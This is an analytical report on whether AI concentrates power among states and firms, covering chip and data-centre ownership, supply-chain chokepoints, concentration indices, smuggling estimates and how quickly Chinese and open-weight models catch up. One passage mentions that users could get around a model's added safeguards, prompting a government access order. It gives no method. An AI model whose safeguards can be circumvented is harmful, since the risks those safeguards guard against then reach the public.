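# Does AI concentrate or distribute power between states and firms?

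## What would it mean for AI to concentrate or distribute power?

A dispute in international relations concerns whether advances in artificial intelligence (AI) will concentrate power in one or two states and a handful of firms or distribute it among many. Both views have some evidence behind them. A small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced AI models, the chips those models need and the data centres that house the chips, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). But within six months of the launch of ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI, people in middle-income countries made up half of its worldwide traffic. By comparison, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, and the internet about 20.

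Many countries use advanced AI, but only a few make it. Whether that amounts to concentrated power depends on what power means and whose power over whom is in question.

### Two senses of power

In the standard political science definition, from Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of A's power as the probability that B does the thing when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not act. In his example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the lecturer threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so the lecturer's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.98.

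Dahl separated power from its base, meaning the resources an actor could use to influence others. AI chips are a base in this sense, so a country can own many of them without changing anyone's behaviour. Dahl also doubted that anyone could put all power on a single scale. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say whether he or the police had more power. The same doubt applies to every ranking of "AI power".

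In a second sense, power is the ability to set the terms on which others operate, without having to command them. Susan Strange (1988), in *States and Markets*, described four structures through which actors hold power in the world economy: security, production, finance and knowledge. Whoever shapes these structures has what she called structural power, the power "to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). If most of the world's programmers build their products around one country's chips and models, that country's technical standards and laws matter everywhere, even if its government threatens no one.

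Structural power is harder to observe than a threat, but its effects can be seen. Dependence can influence a state's choice of technology even when the stronger party never mentions it. The World Bank's chapter *AI's Political Impact* gives a parallel from the late 1990s, when developing countries had to take a position on genetically modified organisms. States with closer ties to the European Union tended to be early to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the safety of such organisms. States closer to the United States ratified it later or not at all.

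### Concentration and polarity

Power is concentrated when a few actors hold most of it, and distributed when many hold comparable amounts. Economists commonly measure concentration in markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

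Scholars of international relations more often count great powers. They call this count polarity, and describe a system as unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has several. Mansfield (1993), in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power*, argued that his colleagues relied too heavily on this count and should look at concentration as well. He had already pointed out in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) that concentration depends on both the number of major powers and the inequality among them. Two states with half the capabilities each score 5,000 on the index, while two with 90 and 10 percent score 8,200, but a scholar who only counts might call both systems bipolar.

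In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. But the two are far from equal in AI-chip cluster performance. He puts the US share of the world total in May 2025 at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

### Three relations that can move apart

Whether AI concentrates power is three questions: how power is divided among states, among firms, and between governments and firms.

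Suppose one firm, in a country called Northland, makes the only useful AI model. A year later, four more Northland firms match it. Power has spread among firms, since a customer turned away by one can try the other four. The balance among states hasn't changed, because every other country still depends on companies that answer to Northland's government. That government then passes a law requiring its permission for each foreign sale, which gives it more power over all five firms even as power has become more evenly spread among them.

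The real figures somewhat resemble the Northland example, but with a rival. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the index for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and found a score of only about 490 by developer in 2025. Concentration by country was much higher. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations 68, and squaring those two shares alone gives a score of about 4,000. A market can therefore be competitive among firms and close to a duopoly among states. These scores are based on the number of releases, so a mediocre model counts as much as the best one, and they cannot show who leads.

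The World Bank instead separates power into four axes, which are between countries, between governments and corporations, between corporations and individuals, and between citizens and states. The last two concern wages, surveillance and propaganda more than world politics. The World Bank doesn't give rivalry among firms its own axis, and treats it mainly as the market structure behind corporations' power over users and workers.

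Governments and firms each hold something the other needs. Governments control access to their markets, set the rules for public purchasing and can restrict exports. Firms control the technology and often understand it better than the officials who regulate them. Segal adds that firms could cut a weaker state off from models or computing capacity in a dispute over tax or content rules. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, doubt that technology companies will replace states, and expect the two to cooperate and fight at the same time. If they are right, a firm can gain power without its government losing any. For example, an American company's power over foreign customers may also give the American government power over them.

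### Who can refuse whom along the supply chain

Much of the leverage in AI comes from the ability to refuse supply. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily bypass. Akimitsu explains why the danger at a chokepoint is usually losing the supply and only rarely paying more for it. If an input makes up a thousandth of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by about a thousandth. Gallium, a metal used in high-performance semiconductors, is an input of this kind. Chipmakers would hardly notice a higher price, but without gallium they cannot make the chips that need it. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States.

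Mining alone gives a country much less leverage. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but China refines most of it, so China holds most of the power to refuse the final buyer.

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips that developers use to train AI models. They choose whose orders to fill, and the US government can forbid a sale through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, technology or services to foreign countries or persons. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and China's Alibaba are investing heavily in chips of their own, which partly reduces their dependence on Nvidia.

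Chip designers such as Nvidia depend on manufacturers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads the world in making advanced chips and does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. It could refuse Nvidia's orders. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine costs $220 million or more. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, supply all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

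Refusing to sell at this stage would hurt everyone further down the chain, but probably the seller too, since few customers can afford such specialised goods. Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist quoted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025), offers a third definition of power, in which the powerful party affects others more than they affect it. By that definition, a monopolist that depends on keeping its buyers has less power than its market share suggests.

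The finished chips go into data centres. The largest data centres belong to a few companies called hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They rent out compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and can refuse to rent it to a start-up or a foreign ministry. Others can delay the hyperscalers' own projects. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and residents have opposed data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico.

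Training a model requires compute and data. A developer without its own data centres has to rent them, often from a hyperscaler that also trains competing models and might refuse to serve a rival or charge it more. Employees also have some say in what their company does. In 2018, Google staff pressed the company to pull out of Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme.

Once a model exists, its developer decides who may use it, unless a government steps in. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and let only a few dozen trusted organisations and the US government test it, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. By July the Trump administration had started to dictate which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access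 to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not grant approval for private companies' releases.

The user comes last, and can refuse only by taking their business elsewhere. That works if a comparable model exists and switching is cheap.

The Bank for International Settlements found in *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026) that firms from the United States and China increasingly work at several of these steps at once. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have narrower roles. None is a leading maker of AI models, but each has a company that the leading makers cannot easily do without.

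### Access and control

Access to AI is the ability to use it, while control is the power to decide whether that use continues and on what terms. Access has become much cheaper. According to the World Bank, processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. The lower price did not give customers any say over whether the service would continue.

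On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Fable, which Anthropic had just released to the public, was a version of Mythos with added safeguards, and the order followed reports that users could get around them. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* noted that the legal basis was unclear, that many of Anthropic's own staff were foreigners and that, by the firm's account, 80 percent of its consumer use was overseas. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

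On Dahl's measure, the government's power over Anthropic in this case was close to the maximum, because Anthropic shut down its best product when ordered to and would almost certainly not have done so that day otherwise. This is one response by one firm, which is too little evidence for a general ranking of governments and firms by power.

The order could work because both models were closed. A model's weights are the numerical values that encode what it learned in training. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers reach the model only through the owner's service. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. (Open-source models also include training data and code.) No government can recall a copy already downloaded.

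Open weights give users only part of the control over AI. Running a model for millions of people takes a data centre full of chips or a contract with a cloud company, and those suppliers can still refuse. The developer also decides whether to release a next version. Meta, for example, released several strong open-weight models but then launched Muse Spark as a closed one. A country that relies on open weights can keep using the model it has, but it can still be denied chips, cloud services or newer models. This is why governments that want AI sovereignty, the ability to make and carry out their own decisions about AI without another state or firm being able to stop them, tend to want chips and data centres too.

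### Why people expect one outcome or the other

Those who expect AI to concentrate power argue that frontier models, advanced chips and large data centres cost so much that only the biggest firms in the richest economies can keep building them. Whoever controls a chokepoint can also decide who else may take part. Leads may compound too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that under super-exponential growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. A developer or government that withholds its strongest models can use them while everyone else makes do with weaker ones.

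Those who expect distribution answer that followers can reach the leader's level a little later by imitation, for instance through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Falling costs let more buyers afford each level of ability. Open weights give people capable models that no developer can take away. Adoption is slow because firms, ministries and armies need electricity, skills and working institutions before they gain much from AI, so other countries have time to catch up before the inventing country can turn its lead into power. States that fear a leader can also balance against it by pooling their efforts or by turning to its main rival, which would be China for countries worried about the United States.

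## Who owns the chips and data centres?

Compute is the easiest input to AI to count, because chips generate invoices, customs declarations and electricity bills. But a country or company can "have" compute because the chips are on its territory, because it owns them or because they run its models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its sister site, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic uses the chips, SpaceX owns both sites, and the US government has jurisdiction over both companies.

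Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much compute exists and who has it. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. To convert another chip, Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations that chip can perform per second by the number the H100 can perform. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

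The H100-equivalent unit leaves out memory and software, which matter a great deal for some work. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, but it is arguably better for running a trained model, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch calculated these shares from customs records and domestic production figures. Segal's shares for May 2025 were similar, but they describe AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat China's figures in such cluster data as a lower bound, because the data include only verified systems and China's computing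 infrastructure is opaque.

Everyone else shares the remaining 18 percent or so. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no reported large concentration of AI chips in operation.

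Counts of data centres are less useful because they treat a small site and a huge one alike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Even the largest sites differ enormously in capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

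### Who owns them

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25 percent of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

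Epoch produces these figures by estimating how many chips each designer has sold, using earnings reports and analysts' research, and then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures and press reports. The method has gaps. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, which can be months before anyone switches the chips on. Some data centres have several owners. Epoch also puts a significant minority of the chips under "other" and does not count smuggled chips under China.

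Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the 5 percent that Chinese companies own on paper and the 10 percent that Epoch locates in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had about another 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. Together, these are about 9 percent of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide.

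Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the quantity each might sell in a year, which gave a median of 700,000.

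These estimates agree reasonably closely, but nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch assumed it could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Epoch's highest estimate of smuggling would mean that most of the AI compute in China was smuggled. Trade statistics give the estimates some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

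### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, mostly from hyperscalers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

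Together the five labs probably used less than half of the chips then running. Recommendation systems, advertising, image generators and smaller developers' models probably used much of the rest. The leading labs' share is likely to grow. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years.

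Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimated this rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than China had from any other source, but called it the least certain part of its count. Including rented chips, ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It reached nearly the same total in a separate calculation based on how much compute Chinese models need. China's share of world compute is therefore about 5 percent by recorded ownership, 10 percent by location and 14 percent by use.

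A small national share can still be enough for one large project. If Beijing pooled all the compute inside China, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on ChinaTalk's figures, it would have roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but nobody else in the country would have any. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger total compute would still matter a great deal for transforming the economy.

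### More concentrated by country than by company

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage shares, measures concentration among countries and among companies on the same scale. The United States has 72 percent of compute and China has 10 percent, which together add 72² + 10² = 5,284 points to the country index. The other 18 percent could add at most 324 points, if a single country had all of it.

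Five companies together own 71 percent. The score is the sum of squared percentage shares, so five equal shares of 14.2 percent would contribute about 202 points each, or about 1,008 in total. The real score must be higher, because unequal shares have a larger sum of squares than equal ones with the same total, and the owners of the other 29 percent also add to it.

Google's 25 percent share contributes 625 points to the concentration score by owner. The other four companies hold 46 percent between them and contribute at least 529 points, so the score is at least 1,154. It is at most 2,500, the score for four equal owners, because no company owns more than Google. Compute is therefore between two and five times as concentrated by country as by owner.

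Some of that difference is arithmetic. The square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares, so grouping companies by country can never lower the score. How much it raises the score depends on where the companies come from. All five hyperscalers are American, so their combined 71 percent counts as one share and contributes 5,041 points. If they came from five different countries, grouping them would not change the score.

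A foreign ministry that the US government denies access to computing power has far fewer alternatives than a start-up refused by Amazon, which can try Amazon's rivals.

Akimitsu also calculated scores for other parts of the supply chain. The scores for cloud services, memory, packaging and lithography (the printing of circuit patterns) appear below. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives how many holders with equal shares would produce it.

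| Part of the supply chain | Score | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by owner | 1,154 to 2,500 | 4 to 8.7 |
| Cloud services, by company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI compute, by country | about 5,300 to 5,600 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Advanced packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography, by company | 10,000 | 1 |

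Companies that own compute face real competition, but they all buy from a few suppliers that face almost none.

### How much China can make for itself

China's position would improve if its own factories could make enough chips to replace foreign ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, which account for computing power, Huawei's output is 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, it is 6 percent. Google's chips widen the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

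Huawei's most urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects those to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use a slower kind. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

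Epoch also estimated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, more than Epoch expects. It still estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

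Other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, had supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 700,000, by ChinaTalk's figures. Counting in H100-equivalents may also understate the value of Huawei's chips, since its newest moves data to and from memory about as fast per dollar as Nvidia's. But even by memory bandwidth, Epoch puts Huawei at only about 3 percent of Nvidia in 2028 if it uses Chinese memory. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

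### Why the concentration lasts

Frontier AI infrastructure costs more than most governments could spend. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, most of it for AI, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The US Congress approved $30 million for a programme that gives academic researchers compute, about one dollar for every $23,000 the companies plan to spend. Costs may keep rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 could need two million chips and cost about $200 billion in hardware.

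A newcomer with that much money would still have to wait for chips. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Customers have already booked its most advanced production lines through 2028, as well as a planned Arizona factory that is not yet under construction. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. It also fears that demand for AI could collapse, so it reserves capacity for customers such as Apple that have a long record of steady orders, which newcomers lack.

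The memory chip business had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. Each time demand rose, they built factories that opened after it had fallen again, and repeated bankruptcies left only three firms. The survivors are wary of repeating that mistake. They and TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had by then set off the AI boom. CNAS attributes much of the current shortage to that caution.

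Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the ASML machines to go in them, which smaller buyers cannot do. The supply of advanced processors was less tight, because the four companies used only about 11 percent of leading-edge capacity and could outbid phone makers for more. Epoch expects outbidding them to become harder.

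Construction speed also helps determine where data centres are built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States. In the model, a one-year delay in opening costs the site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs less. Losing the usual state tax incentives costs about 60 percent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much. Cheap land and labour make little difference because most of the money goes on computing equipment, whose price is similar everywhere.

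The United States and the United Arab Emirates topped the resulting ranking of countries, largely because big projects move fastest there. Germany, where projects take longest, came last. The ranking is sensitive to build times. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

Geographic concentration of data centres is the easiest kind for a government to change, since it can speed up permits and grid connections but cannot quickly create another TSMC. Building in new places may not change who owns the data centres, however. An American hyperscaler could own a new data centre in India, and the US government would keep much of its influence over the chips inside.

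### What could weaken the American position

Most of the chips in American data centres came from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. According to an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026), a war there would reduce US GDP by 6.6 percent in the first year, China's by 11 percent and South Korea's by 23 percent. Epoch AI also found that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a wider economic decoupling.

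Losing Taiwan would affect AI differently from the economy as a whole. It might stop production of most new American AI chips but leave many Chinese ones in production, because Nvidia depends on TSMC while Huawei increasingly uses SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. The United States would still have its installed chips, about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 72 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If Huawei went on producing 880,000 a year, China would need roughly 14 years to match that. Chinese output would probably grow if its factories could keep running through a war, but the American lead would still take years to disappear.

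TSMC is moving some production to the United States. Its first Arizona factory is already making advanced chips, and the company plans five more as part of a $165 billion investment. The United States would still need its allies for ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Japanese silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers print chips. Japan supplies about 90 percent of the world's wafers, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*.

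Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition to data centres are becoming tighter constraints in the United States. In their model, one extra year of delay drops the country from first in the ranking to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Local opponents who delay projects by a year could therefore push some investment abroad without any change in national policy.

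China has the opposite problem, with plenty of electricity and too few chips. The American bank JPMorganChase lists vast energy infrastructure among China's strengths in AI. Chinese data centres need more electricity for the same amount of computing because their chips are less efficient. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, while OpenAI's data centres averaged about 1.1 kilowatts at the end of 2025.

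The value of China's electricity advantage depends on which input is scarcest. Electricity was the most common bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS found that chips had replaced it by 2026, and spare electricity cannot make up for missing chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that electricity will be the main limit on growth towards 2030. Even then, China could make full use of its electricity only if it had enough memory for its chips.

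## How quickly do followers match the leading models?

Chinese developers have a small fraction of America's chips, yet their models perform about as well as American models did some months earlier. This is the best evidence for the view that AI distributes power. If rivals match every advance within half a year, and some of them publish their models' weights, a lead in chips gives only a temporary advantage.

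That head start, called the capability lag, is the time a follower takes to reach a level of performance the leader has already reached. Its length depends on how one measures it, and it might be much longer if followers had no help from the leaders.

### Turning benchmarks into months

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for testing models. A single benchmark measures models poorly across a wide range of ability, because strong models soon get nearly everything right on an easy one and weak models get nearly everything wrong on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method in plain terms in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

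Each benchmark gets two numbers. Its difficulty, D, is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and its slope, a, is how sharply scores rise with capability. Each model gets one number, its capability, C. The predicted score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, one at 155 should score 73 percent and one at 145 should score 27 percent. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce models' actual scores, so models don't all have to take the same tests. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

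A follower's lag is the time between the date a leading model first passed its score and the follower's own release. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in data from Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But the score's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind, and one at the top would put it level with the leaders. The average lag of several models is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one.

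### How long the lag is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a version of the index for cyber skills among its findings. Other groups have used different tests to measure how far followers lag. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. NDTV reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who separated public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones.

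| Follower | Measure | Lag behind the leaders, in months | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Epoch's index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Epoch's index | About 3 on average | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Epoch's index | 4 on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese open-weight models | UK institute's study | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | 2026 | NDTV |
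| Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 | September 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Open-weight models | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | Before June 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Chinese models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | Before June 2026 | Hindustan Times |

### Why the measures disagree

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch's average for China goes back to 2023, while its four-month figure for open-weight models covers only 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two figures largely describe the same developers. Epoch and the UK institute also disagree about the trend. The institute found the lag shrinking between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch found it growing slightly.

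The gap between public and private benchmarks is a stronger reason to doubt the short lags. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, since published questions easily end up in training data. A US government study in May 2026 found a lag similar to the one on private benchmarks. Part of the gap may also come from how the models are tested. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score.

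Lags also vary by skill. According to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

Gaps in percent can mislead even more than gaps in months. In April 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on the Stanford AI Index. The index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena at 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023, and War on the Rocks repeats this figure. Arena is a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to *United States vs China*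 (Live Trading News, 2026). The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between them means very little. By the usual formula, a 39-point gap means that voters would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time, a real but modest preference, mostly on everyday questions that both models handle well.

All the lags in the table are measured backward, from the follower's latest model to the date when the leaders were equally good. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level, and it is longer if the leaders have just made a large jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was such a jump, and scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match it in March 2027, 11 months later.

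The usual measures of the lag count from a model's public release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it and more than three months before the public got a related model, Fable 5. Such delays would cancel out only if Chinese labs held their models back equally long, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that they rush models out. It adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Any lag based on public releases is therefore probably too short.

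### How followers catch up

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has to get more out of each chip to match the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so most shortcuts narrow it less than they appear to.

Better algorithms save compute. Chinese labs have invented some important ones, and DeepSeek is known for making models cheaper to run. But finding new algorithms takes many experiments, which use more of the labs' compute than the final training runs do. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, produced the transformer design behind today's language models, the scaling laws used to predict their performance, and the first reasoning models.

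Followers can copy an idea more quickly when it has been fully or partly published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Sometimes followers only need to know that something is possible. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers), several labs released their own within months.

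The most famous of these followers was DeepSeek's R1, released with open weights on 20 January 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and many people decided that China had caught up. RAND forecast that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but they did not. DeepSeek had copied one breakthrough very quickly, but the leaders kept improving. That December, DeepSeek's newest model scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's scored 152.0.

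Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leading firms. Epoch found that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. The pay gap may matter less than it used to. Rogelberg reports that the flow of AI experts to the United States is dwindling, and a growing number of China's best researchers stay at home.

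Chinese labs also rent American chips in other countries, because US rules long covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

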